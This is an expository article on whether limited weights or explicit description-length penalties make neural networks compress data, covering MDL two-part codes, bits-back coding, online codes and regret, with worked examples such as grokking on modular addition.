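# Limited weights and explicit description-length penalties as sources of compression in neural networks

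## Neural networks as compressors of data

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a body of data. Two pressures can push the network to fit the data compactly. It may have too few weights to store everything that would improve its predictions, or its training objective may penalise the length of its own description, so that a longer description is favoured only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Large language models are usually trained under the first pressure but not the second. Whether limited weights can substitute for the penalty matters for whether these networks learn general procedures or store cases and shortcuts that happen to work on the training text.

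### Loss as code length

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to lower this loss.

With logarithms in base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A token to which the model assigns probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, because 1/8 is 2 to the power −3. A token with probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and a token with probability 1 has a loss of zero. Probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their losses add. For example, three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4 have a joint probability of 1/64 and a total loss of 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 bits. Summed over a whole dataset, the loss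 is the dataset's code length under the model, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the data to a receiver who already has the same model.

Arithmetic coding produces a file of about that length. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each symbol, shrinks the interval to a fraction equal to the probability the model gave that symbol. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, use the string "AIXI" as an example. The letter A, with probability 0.45, narrows the interval to 0 to 0.45, and the letter I then narrows it to 0.09 to 0.36. After four letters, seven binary digits are enough to specify a number inside the remaining interval. Likely text leaves a wide interval, so fewer digits are needed. The receiver runs the same model, retraces the intervals and recovers the text exactly.

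*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) states that a next-token predictor can be used to compress a string to within 2 bits of its summed loss, with the 2 bits added once for the entire string rather than for each token. Conversely, the paper proves that any efficient compressor that preserves the alphabetical order of its inputs yields a next-token predictor whose expected loss is no greater than the compressor's expected code length. This guarantee does not extend to compressors that scramble the order, at least if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, on which much of cryptography relies).

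In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of the same name, with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a code that treated them all as equally likely would use just under 17 bits for each. By the end of training, the model's loss on text kept out of training was 2.58, which is about 3.7 bits per token if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is conventional.

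### Three meanings of "compression"

All of this assumes that the receiver already has the model. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, concede that, strictly, the count should also include the bits needed to encode the model's parameters. Delétang and colleagues did count them. They used Llama 2 7B, which has seven billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary compression program gzip. But at two bytes per weight the model itself takes up some 14 gigabytes, and including it raised the total to 1,408.9% of the original. For a much smaller network of 3.2 million weights, trained on the first tenth of the same file, including the weights raised the figure only from 17.0% to 17.7%. Compressing the weights themselves saved little, as gzip reduced those of another small network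 to just 92.2% of their size.

So a network can give the data a short code while its weights, as stored, need a very long one. The figure of 14 gigabytes depends on a crude way of storing the weights. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) found that, with a code that sends no weights, even networks with very many parameters compress their data well. Still, the loss measures only the length of the code for the data, not the length of the weights' description.

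The function that the weights compute may be far simpler than the weights themselves. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but does not change any output. Many digits of many weights may not affect the output either. The natural measure of the function's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it in some fixed programming language. Changing the language shifts this number by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, but the length of any program that computes the function is an upper bound.

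A short description of the weights guarantees a short program for the function, because the program can consist of that description and a fixed piece of code that runs the network. But a short program does not guarantee that the weights have a short description or that the data get short codes. For example, a program that gives every token the same probability is very short, but encoding OPEN-1B's text with it takes 17 bits per token.

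### Lookup tables, heuristics and compact algorithms

Addition modulo a prime, such as 113, illustrates the differences. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

A lookup table stores each answer separately. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits, so the full table needs about 87,000 bits. A table that covers only the training questions contains no answers to the others.

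A heuristic is a simple rule that gives the right answer in only some cases. For addition modulo 113, adding the numbers and ignoring the modulus is right whenever the total stays below 113, which happens for 6,441 of the 12,769 questions, slightly more than half. Networks can combine many such rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how four pretrained language models do ordinary arithmetic and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". When Llama 3 8B completes "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the operands or the result. No single neuron determines the answer, but their small contributions add up to give 158 the highest score. An automated procedure matched 91% of the most influential neurons for each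 operation to rules of this kind. The models therefore use many partial rules rather than memorizing whole problems or applying a single method throughout, and each additional rule lengthens the description of what they compute.

A compact algorithm has a description that is short relative to the number of cases it handles correctly. For P = 113, "add and take the remainder" fits on one line and covers all 12,769 questions. A full table of answers for a prime P needs P² × log₂ P bits, whereas the rule needs a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ P bits to name P. For a prime near one million, the table needs about 20 trillion bits, while the rule is only about a dozen bits longer than it was for P = 113.

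Networks do find compact algorithms for this task, though not the one on that line. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the questions for P = 113 and then worked out what its weights computed. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations, and going past 113 becomes going once round. The score it gives to a candidate answer c is close to a weighted sum of terms

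cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for just five values of k. At the correct c every cosine equals 1. At a wrong c the five waves disagree and partly cancel. One wave would in principle be enough, but its best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1, and combining several frequencies widens that margin. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance; when they removed the other 95% of frequencies, performance slightly improved.

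That network has more than 200,000 weights. At 16 bits each, they take up over 3 million bits, more than thirty times the length of the complete answer table. Yet a single line of code can compute the same function.

The network also learned the algorithm only after memorizing its training questions. It first answered those perfectly and the others poorly, and it took around 10,000 passes through the data to answer nearly all the unseen questions correctly. In between, its weights contained both solutions. Training included strong weight decay, a rule that shrinks all weights a little at every step, and the late improvement did not occur without some regularization of this kind. The experiment is good evidence that the same weights can contain both a table and an algorithm. Because it relied on regularization, it is poor evidence that minimizing the loss alone would have produced the algorithm.

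A task can also have more than one compact solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how changes to the training settings led networks to different circuits for modular addition, which researchers have named "Clock" and "Pizza". The difference between memorizing a table and learning an algorithm is measurable even in very small networks. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied networks with about 12,000 weights and found that outputs repeated periodically with the inputs far more in networks that generalized than in those that memorized. The correlation between periodicity and accuracy on unseen questions was 0.65 for modulus 10 and 0.37 for modulus 7.

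### Seeing each item once

Language models are now usually pretrained for a single epoch, or one full pass over the data, so they see almost every piece of data once instead of thousands of times. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, listed 100 epochs for the first GPT model and 40 for BERT, and argued for collecting more text instead of repeating it. In one comparison, a model with 45 million weights was trained either on 45 million tokens for ten epochs or on 450 million tokens for one. The single-epoch run matched the other's best loss in 20,000 steps instead of 65,000 and showed no overfitting, which is when a model does better on its training data than on new data.

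Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, points out that, given the source of the data, an item the model has not yet been trained on is statistically independent of the current weights. The loss on that item, measured just before the model is updated on it, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data. A second pass over the data breaks this independence, because the weights may already contain information about the item. In OPEN-1B's single-pass training, no document was repeated, and the final training loss was 2.60, close to the 2.58 on held-out text.

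Suppose a random 40-digit serial number appears once in the training stream. It takes about 133 bits to encode, since nothing before it helps to predict it. The training step that follows pushes the weights towards reproducing the number, because that step depends only on the loss on the current data. If the step succeeded completely, a second occurrence would take almost no bits to encode. But the number never appears again, so memorizing it doesn't reduce the loss on any later item, and it uses space in the weights that could have held something more useful.

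This removes the benefit of storing one-off items, but not of storing things that recur. The capital of France appears in many documents, and a model that stores it saves bits in all of them. Heuristics also save bits each time their pattern recurs. Even for modular addition, the benefit of memorizing answers depends on the number of possible questions. In an endless stream of random questions modulo 113, each one returns about every 12,769 questions, so a table soon saves more bits than it takes to store. With a prime near one million, there are about a trillion possible questions, and memorizing a billion of them would cover only one in a thousand.

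Real pretraining is also only roughly single-epoch. OPEN-1B's training data kept near-duplicates shared between two of its web collections. The recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open language model, repeats the best web pages up to seven times and drops the worst. Good text is running short, and repeated text loses little value at first. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured a token in its second epoch at 0.87 to 1.02 times the value of a fresh one. In their runs, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four to ten epochs, depending on how much training each weight received. After enough passes, storing an item starts to lower the training loss, and Aitchison's argument no longer applies to that item.

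### The missing term

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the full cost of a set of examples, each an input x with a label y, as

L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x).

The sum is the code length of the labels under the model p. L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and its smallest possible value is the model's Kolmogorov complexity. A description that sends the model first and then the data encoded with it is a two-part code, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls its model term a complexity penalty. For a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, and pretraining minimizes only the sum. Many recipes, including OPEN-1B's, add weight decay, which penalizes the size of the weights rather than the number of bits needed to describe them.

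Pretraining includes no penalty for the length of the model's description, but it does use a fixed number of weights, N, which engineers choose before it starts. At 16 bits per weight, a file of N weights is 16N bits long whatever the network has learned. If a table and an algorithm both fit into N weights and predict equally well, they have the same loss and the same file size, although the one with the shorter description has the lower two-part total. The limit on weights can therefore favour some solutions over others only by excluding those that do not fit. The question is whether this limit can have the same effect as an explicit penalty on description length.

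## Two-part codes and the explicit charge for a model

The penalty that pretraining leaves out is an old idea in statistics. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) proposed choosing the model that allows a series of observations to be written down in the fewest digits. The total includes the digits that describe the model, so minimizing it determines both the number of parameters and their values. Wallace and Boulton had used a similar scheme ten years earlier to cluster data, as Hansen and Yu recount in *Model Selection and the Principle of Minimum Description Length*.

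The scheme is easiest to picture as a message. A sender and a receiver agree in advance on a set of possible models and on a code for naming them. The sender then obtains some data, D, picks a model M, transmits its name, and transmits the data with a code based on M. This is a two-part code, and its total length is

L(M) + L(D | M),

and the two-part form of the minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the M that minimizes this total. L(D | M) is the summed loss of the data under the model, and L(M) is the explicit charge for the model.

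Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* uses binary sequences to show what goes wrong when the model's description length, L(M), is left out. A Markov chain of order m predicts each digit from the m digits before it, and needs 2ᵐ parameters, one for each possible context. For a sequence of n digits, minimizing L(D | M) alone typically selects a chain of order n − 1 that gives the observed sequence probability 1. L(D | M) is then zero, but only because the model encodes the whole sequence, and L(M) counts the bits needed to do that.

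### Every code is a prior

Computing L(M) requires a code for models. The receiver must be able to tell where each codeword ends, so no codeword may be the start of another. For three models, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 meet this condition. Their lengths L are 1, 2 and 2 bits, so the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over the codewords is 2⁻¹ + 2⁻² + 2⁻² = 1. By the Kraft inequality, this sum cannot exceed 1 for any such code, and a code exists for any list of whole-number lengths that meets this limit.

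Code lengths therefore correspond to probabilities. A model with an L-bit name in effect has probability 2⁻ᴸ, and a model with probability Q can have a name of −log₂ Q bits, rounded up. Choosing a code for models amounts to choosing a prior, the probability that a Bayesian statistician gives each model before seeing the data. Minimizing the two-part total maximizes the prior times the probability of the data given the model, so it selects the most probable model given the data under Bayes' rule. In Grünwald's account, the prior is a tool for getting short codes, so nobody has to believe it, and it makes sense even when all the models are known to be wrong.

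Since the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, giving some models shorter codewords means giving others longer ones. A code that assigns equal probability to nine models needs log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, for each.

### What a parameter costs

A coin's bias, θ, can be any number between 0 and 1, and no code with finite codewords can represent them all. The sender therefore has to round θ to a value on a grid agreed with the receiver, and the two have to decide how fine to make the grid.

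Suppose that n flips produce a fraction θ̂ of heads, which is also the value of θ that gives the flips their shortest code. On a grid with spacing δ there are 1/δ values, so naming one takes log₂(1/δ) bits. Rounding θ̂ by an amount ε lengthens the code for the flips by about

nε² / (2 ln 2 · θ̂(1 − θ̂)) bits.

The error enters as a square because the code length is at its minimum at θ̂, where its slope is zero. With rounding errors spread evenly, ε² averages δ²/12. A finer grid makes the name longer and the flips cheaper, and the sum of the two costs is smallest when

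δ = √(12 θ̂(1 − θ̂) / n).

The best spacing between allowed values is thus proportional to 1/√n. The fraction of heads typically differs from the coin's true bias by roughly this much, so further digits would mostly reflect chance. At this spacing, specifying the value takes ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant, and rounding adds another 0.7 bits on average.

For 1,000 flips with 700 heads, the formula gives a spacing of 0.05, so the grid has 20 values and naming one takes 4.3 bits. Rounding adds 0.7 bits, which brings the total for the parameter to about 5 bits, in line with ½ log₂ 1,000 = 4.98. The flips themselves take about 881 bits, for a total of 886, whereas a code for a fair coin needs 1,000. Stating the exact number of heads would take log₂ 1,001, or 10 bits, and shorten the description of the flips by less than one bit on average. With only 510 heads, the parameter would save 0.3 bits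 but add 5, so the sender should describe the coin as fair. Under this code, including the bias starts to shorten the message at about 542 heads.

Better codes hardly change the figure. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes a code that minimizes the worst-case extra length relative to the best setting of θ in hindsight. For 1,000 flips, that extra length is about 5.3 bits.

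A model with k parameters pays this price k times, which gives the classical charge of

(k/2) log₂ n bits.

Rissanen derived the formula in 1978, and Schwarz reached it the same year by a Bayesian route. Statisticians have proved it for well-behaved families of models, such as the normal and Poisson distributions and many kinds of regression, with k fixed while n grows. Grünwald warns that as k approaches n, each further parameter adds much less than ½ log₂ n bits to the code length. He also warns that the formula often works poorly in practice because the number of parameters is the only property of a model it includes.

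Neural networks do not meet the conditions, since some of their weights can change without altering any output. As a rough guide, the formula would assign OPEN-1B, which has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens, about 19 bits per weight, or 31 billion bits in total. Encoding the training text at the model's final loss would take about 1.5 trillion bits. The total for the weights would be the same whatever their values, because the formula depends only on k and n.

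### Fixed precision cannot tell solutions apart

A code that sends every weight at the same fixed precision has the same limitation. Wiedemann, Marban and colleagues (2018) explain in *Entropy-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* that if each of N weights can have any of K values, and all values have codewords of the same length, every network of that architecture takes N log₂ K bits to describe. Because this length is constant, the two-part total ranks these networks during training exactly as the loss alone does.

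We can still use such a code to choose between architectures. A network with twice as many weights takes twice as many bits to describe, so it is preferable only if it shortens the encoded data by more than the extra bits. But for the small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, the code would use the same number of bits for the weights before and after the algorithm replaced the memorized answers.

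To favor some solutions over others, a code must give some weight settings shorter descriptions. By the Kraft inequality, the other settings must then have longer ones, so the code's designer has to decide which kinds of network get the shorter descriptions.

### Small, sparse, repeated or imprecise weights

The most familiar choice favours small weights. Suppose the sender rounds weights to a fine spacing t and codes them under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. A weight w then costs

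log₂(σ√(2π)/t) + w²/(2σ² ln 2) bits.

Only the w² term depends on the weight, so the code length for the whole network is a constant plus a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. With σ = 0.1 and t = 0.001, a weight of zero takes 8 bits and a weight of 0.3 takes 14.5. A uniform code for the range from −1 to 1 would use 11 bits for either. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, pointed out that adding this code length to the loss gives ordinary weight decay. The penalty is therefore a description length, but under a code whose lengths depend only on the sizes of the weights.

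Another choice is to favour networks in which most weights are zero. If 95% of a million weights are zero, identifying them takes about 286,000 bits, and sending the other 50,000 at 16 bits each takes 800,000. The total is about 1.1 million bits, compared with 16 million for sending every weight at 16 bits.

Weights that share a few values take few bits to describe for a similar reason. Wiedemann and colleagues first send a list of the values that occur and how often each does, and then give frequent values short codewords. If a million weights have only four values, one of which accounts for 97% of them and the others for 1% each, the weights take an average of 0.24 bits each. Zeros also take few bits, as long as zero is the common value. But the code length changes in jumps as weights move from one value to another, so gradient training cannot minimize it directly. Wiedemann and colleagues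 therefore replaced each weight with a set of probabilities over the allowed values, which can change smoothly, and chose the most likely value at the end. They compressed one image-recognition network 71-fold with little loss of accuracy.

Nowlan and Hinton proposed a prior with several peaks as a smoother way to favour repeated values. Hinton and van Camp give the example of a network that needs a few weights near 1 and the rest near 0. No single bell curve fits both groups well, but under a mixture of two narrow ones, the weights in both groups take few bits to encode. During training, the peaks and clusters of weights move towards each other.

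All these codes send every weight with the same precision, which Hinton and van Camp call "a terrible waste of bits". Some weights need many digits, while others could be off by half their value without much effect on the predictions. A good code would use more bits for a weight only where the extra precision improves the fit.

### Noisy weights and bits-back coding

Hinton and van Camp gave each weight a distribution instead of a single value. Training adjusts a mean and a variance for every weight, and the network must predict well on average when its weights are drawn at random from these distributions. A wide distribution means the weight's exact value hardly matters.

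The bits-back argument shows that such a weight takes fewer bits to send, even though the sender must now send two numbers instead of one. According to Honkela and Valpola's *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (2004), Wallace introduced this kind of coding in 1990. Let P be the prior that the sender and receiver have agreed on for a weight, and Q the distribution that training produced. The receiver already has the training inputs and needs the correct outputs.

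1. The sender draws a definite value w from Q, to a very fine tolerance t. The draw uses up a string of random bits, about −log₂ t − log₂ Q(w) of them. These need not be meaningless: any other message that looks random, such as a compressed file, will do.
2. The sender transmits w with the code based on P. This takes −log₂ t − log₂ P(w) bits, which is a lot because t is tiny.
3. The sender transmits the corrections that turn the network's outputs, computed with the drawn weights, into the correct outputs.
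4. The receiver now has the full training set. By running the same training procedure, the receiver obtains exactly the same Q.
5. Knowing both Q and w, the receiver works out which random bits the sender must have used to draw w. Those bits have reached the receiver too, so they come off the bill.

The tolerance cancels, and the expected net description length of the weight is the average of log₂(Q(w)/P(w)) over values drawn from Q. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which is zero when they are the same.

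If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the tolerance is one millionth, a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 takes 21.6 bits to send. The receiver recovers 21.0 random bits, so the net length is 0.6 bits. If the network needs the same weight to have a standard deviation of 0.01, the net length is 6.1 bits. A weight that training leaves at the prior has a net length of zero. The message never has to be sent, because the training objective depends only on its length.

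Noise in the weights makes the outputs less accurate and the corrections longer. For each weight separately, training balances this added length against the bits that noise saves in describing the weight. Where the data determine a weight about as well as flips determine a coin's bias, the standard deviation of Q shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the weight's net code length grows by ½ log₂ n bits. This is the classical code length for a parameter, but here it applies only to weights whose values the data determine. Two networks with the same architecture and the same loss can therefore need very different numbers of bits for their weights.

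The small transformer that learned modular addition could therefore have a short description if its algorithm survived heavy noise in most of the weights. Whether it does must be tested empirically, because the bits-back argument does not guarantee that a compact algorithm will tolerate more noise than a memorized table. A network could implement a simple function in a fragile way.

In 1993 the method was practical only for small networks. Hinton and van Camp could compute the effect of the noise exactly for networks with one layer of hidden units and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) introduced a version that uses random sampling and can be applied to most networks, along with a simple rule for removing weights. Statisticians know the same objective as variational Bayesian learning, in which Q approximates the distribution that Bayes' rule would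 give.

### The objection that the code is arbitrary

All these description lengths depend on the choice of code. A model with a long description under one code can have a short one under another, and a designer could even assign the one-bit codeword 0 to a network that has memorized the training set. The MDL principle therefore seems only to reflect the preferences of whoever chose the code.

He and Lin (2020), in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, trained networks to generate images of handwritten digits and measured the code length of the images under Gaussian priors of different widths. Only standard deviations close to 0.1 gave good results. The code was shortest when they used no prior, which was possible because they encoded each class of digit with a model trained on the classes before it.

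The rules of coding remove some of the freedom. The parties must fix the code before they see the data, and at most two models can have one-bit names. Grünwald shows that even letting the code for Markov chains vary with the length of the sequence can be enough for the memorizing chain to be selected again. Hinton and van Camp departed from the first rule by fitting the mean and variance of the prior to the trained weights. They did not count the bits needed to send those two numbers, and remarked, "This is a funny kind of prior!" Those bits would add very little to the description of a whole network, but a prior with as many adjustable numbers as the network has weights could contain the entire solution without its bits being counted.

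The more fundamental reply is the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, the result that a change of language shifts it by at most a constant. Let A and B be two general-purpose programming languages, and write K_A(x) and K_B(x) for the lengths of the shortest programs for x in each. An interpreter for B, written in A, is a program of some fixed length c. Put it in front of the shortest program for x in B, and the result is a program for x in A. Hence

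K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

for every x, and the same holds in the other direction with an interpreter for A written in B.

How much protection the theorem gives depends on the size of the constant. Suppose each interpreter takes 50,000 bits. Changing the language can then alter the difference between two complexities by up to 100,000 bits. Now suppose a function agrees with addition modulo 113 on 30% of the questions and gives patternless answers to the rest. Those answers take about 61,000 bits to specify, so the theorem does not rule out a language in which this function is simpler than the addition rule. With a prime near one million, the patternless answers take about 14 trillion bits, and switching between these languages could not make the patternless function simpler. Grünwald therefore regards the theorem as weak protection for small samples.

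The theorem also applies only to general-purpose languages, and a Gaussian prior over weights is not one. For weights with a typical size of 0.1, sent to a fixed precision, a prior with standard deviation 1 takes about 2.6 more bits per weight than one with standard deviation 0.1. This difference grows with the network and reaches 2.6 billion bits for a billion weights. Sending the best standard deviation first would remove this gap for a few bits. But no choice of standard deviation lets a Gaussian code exploit a pattern such as one block of weights being an exact copy of another, which a short program could express. A long description under such a code may therefore mean only that the weights have a pattern the code cannot use.

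Grünwald also replies that any fixed code will eventually lead to the true source of the data, provided that the source is among the models and has a codeword of finite length, although a poor code can greatly increase the amount of data required. He adds that one can choose the code by a criterion instead of by taste, namely the one with the smallest worst-case excess length over the best model in hindsight. Grünwald and Roos describe how this criterion led statisticians from two-part codes to codes that do not send parameters. It removes the arbitrariness completely for a few well-behaved models, but some preference has to remain for very large or infinite collections of models.

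Grünwald argues that penalizing complexity is a strategy for learning from limited data and does not assume that simple models are more likely to be true. This is his answer to the objection that the world is complicated, so a complexity penalty must favour false models. As data accumulate, the number of bits saved by a better-fitting model grows in proportion to n and the penalty grows only with the logarithm of n, so the chosen model can become as complex as the data warrant. The strategy can still fail when none of the models is right. Grünwald and Langford constructed classification problems in which a version of MDL keeps choosing an overly complex model, no matter how much data it has. No setting of a language model's weights is likely to match the true source of human text, so even an explicit description-length penalty has no general guarantee of success for language models.

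## Online codes and what the training loss pays for

Pretraining minimizes the code length of the data and has no separate term for the model's description length, but there is a serious argument that the training loss already includes it. Early in training, the network has learned little, so it needs extra bits to encode each item, and it learns from those same items. On this view, the early part of the loss curve contains the model's description length. A code that never sends any weights makes the argument precise.

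### Sending a model without sending its weights

A sender and a receiver agree on everything that determines a training run except the data, which only the sender has. They use the same architecture, optimizer, optimizer settings, and random seed for the initial weights, so each builds the same untrained network.

1. The sender encodes the first batch with the untrained network's probabilities and transmits it.
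2. The receiver decodes the batch with an identical network.
3. Both train on the batch for one step. They follow the same procedure with the same random numbers, so their networks stay identical.
4. The sender encodes the next batch with the updated network, and the two repeat the cycle until the data run out.

At the end, the receiver holds the whole dataset and also the trained network, correct to the last digit of every weight, although no message contained a weight. This is an online code. Statisticians also call it prequential, a contraction of "predictive sequential". Write p₀ for the untrained network and pᵢ for the network after training on the first i items. The code length is

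L_online = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(xᵢ).

Each term is the loss on an item just before the network trains on it, which training software already computes at every step. In single-epoch training, the online code length is therefore the loss summed over all tokens, plus a small fixed number of bits to describe the set-up. When training makes several passes over the data, only the first adds to the code length, because after that pass the receiver has all the data and can run the later passes alone. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore sum the training loss over the first epoch only.

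Suppose a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 flips, and the two parties predict each flip from the earlier ones, giving heads the probability (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). The first flip takes 1 bit, and all 1,000 take about 886 bits, whatever their order. The two-part code took the same total, including about 5 bits to state the coin's bias. The online code never states the bias, but it uses about 5 extra bits because it makes its early predictions from too few flips to estimate the bias well.

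### Regret as the cost of the model

The online code length covers the data and the model together. To separate them, subtract the number of bits the same data would take if the receiver had held the trained network from the start. The difference is the regret:

R = Σ [−log₂ pᵢ₋₁(xᵢ)] − Σ [−log₂ pₙ(xᵢ)],

where pₙ is the final network. As an illustration, take two training runs on 8,000 tokens, with the loss in bits per token for each block of 1,000:

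| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 10.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Run B | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Suppose both final networks encode all the tokens at 4.0 bits each, or 32,000 bits in total. The online code takes 44,000 bits in run A and 57,500 in run B, so the regrets are 12,000 and 25,500 bits. Regret is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. Marty and colleagues use regret to estimate a trained network's description length, so a simple model in their sense is one that the network learns from few examples.

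For one kind of learner, the online code is never longer than the two-part code. Suppose the learner predicts with a mixture of all the models that have codewords, gives each model M a starting weight of 2 to the power −L(M), and updates these weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The probability that the mixture gives the whole dataset D is at least M's starting weight times the probability that M gives it. Taking logarithms,

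L_online ≤ L(M) + L(D | M)

for every M. This learner has no penalty term in its loss, yet it needs at most L(M) more bits than a receiver who knew M in advance.

Gradient descent on a neural network has no such guarantee. Learning a compact algorithm can incur a large regret if gradient descent is slow to find it, as it was with addition modulo 113.

### Code lengths for image labels

Blier and Ollivier measured such code lengths in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. In their setup, the receiver has the images but not the labels. The training sets were MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes). The table gives lengths in thousands of bits. The variational code is the bits-back scheme with noisy weights.

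| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the ten classes | 199 | 166 |
| 32-bit weights alone, without the labels | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Variational, model included | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Online, model included | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The networks with the shortest online codes correctly classified 99.5% of new digits and 93.3% of new CIFAR-10 photographs. The best variational network got fewer than 70% of the photographs right. Its code was also twice as long as the one from standard training, which is awkward for explicit penalties because variational training minimizes its total code length directly. Blier and Ollivier left the reason open. The optimization may have been poor, or the Gaussians that described the noise may have been too crude. Gaussian priors of other widths gave similar results.

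The figures show that large networks can compress labels even when the bits needed to describe the model are counted. They are weaker evidence that training itself tends to find models with short descriptions, because the researchers tried several architectures and reported the one with the shortest code. They also used early stopping and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

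Some of the regret reflects a large network's poor predictions on the first examples more than its final weights. On CIFAR-10, the best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but its total code length stayed above the uniform code's until about 5,000. Switching between models during encoding shortened the code further.

### How closely regret tracks the description length

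*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives two reasons why regret is only a rough estimate of a model's description length. First, both code lengths in the formula are upper bounds on the shortest possible ones, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound itself. Second, even if a program of that length exists, it may take far longer to run than the original training.

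The estimate can also be very high. OPEN-1B's final loss was about 3.7 bits per token. If its loss averaged 3.8 bits per token over all 400 billion tokens, the regret would be 40 billion bits, whereas storing its weights at 16 bits each takes 26 billion bits.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a code that explicitly transmits a trained network. A student network proposes training examples drawn from its own predictions, and a teacher network, trained on real data, picks among them so that the chosen examples follow the teacher's distribution. The message contains only the index of each chosen example, which takes few bits where student and teacher already agree. With networks of 100 million weights and 2 billion training tokens, this code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the online code, and its length was also well below the regret. At equal loss,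 larger networks had shorter codes, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. The code describes the student, not the teacher, and it never gets shorter when the student forgets something. Still, these results are good evidence that both regret and the number of weights can greatly overstate how much a network has learned.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* gives a theorem in the other direction, a lower bound on regret. Repeating the same training on the same images, with labels drawn afresh each time from their true distribution, produces a distribution over trained weights, and so a code for them. Expected regret is at least the expected description length of the weights under that code, minus the bits that bits-back coding recovers from any randomness in training. The code gives short codewords to weights that training often produces, so weights with a short description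 are typical results of training and need not compute a simple function.

The theorem requires the trained network to give the training labels at least as much probability as would an observer who knew the images, the final weights and the training procedure. For given images and weights, both sets of probabilities add up to 1 over all possible labellings, so the network can meet this condition for every labelling only if its probabilities equal the observer's.

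A weaker version needs no such condition. The weights cannot carry more information about the labels than the labels contain, and the online code is on average at least as long as that information content. Regret can therefore fall short of the information in the weights by at most the final network's own code length for the labels. That length is close to zero for a classifier that fits its training labels almost perfectly, but for OPEN-1B it is about 1.5 trillion bits, nearly sixty times the size of the weight file, so the lower bound on regret is useless. The paper identifies large-scale pretraining as a case that strains its assumption of a near-perfect fit.

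Its experiments covered 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The networks varied in depth, batch size and amount of regularization. Regret correlated with the generalization gap, the difference between the loss on new and on training images, at 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.9 on CIFAR-100. A rival estimate of the information in the weights reached only 0.25 on CIFAR-10. Three badly underfitted networks on CIFAR-100 had negative regret, although a description length cannot be negative. Every term in the online code is a loss on images that the network had not yet trained on, so regret is already a sum of differences between losses on unseen and seen data, which makes the high correlations less surprising.

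Donoway and colleagues define a related quantity, excess description length, by subtracting the final network's loss on new data instead of its loss on the training data:

EDL = L_online − n × (test loss).

Regret exceeds the excess description length by the number of bits that the final network saves on its training items compared with new ones. For example, the online code for 50,000 random labels in ten classes takes at least about 166,000 bits on average, because the images don't help to predict them. If the network later memorizes all the labels, its loss on them is zero and the regret is the whole online code length. The excess description length is zero if the network encoded the labels at the uniform rate and still gives uniform predictions on new images. It can be negative if memorizing has made the network overconfident.

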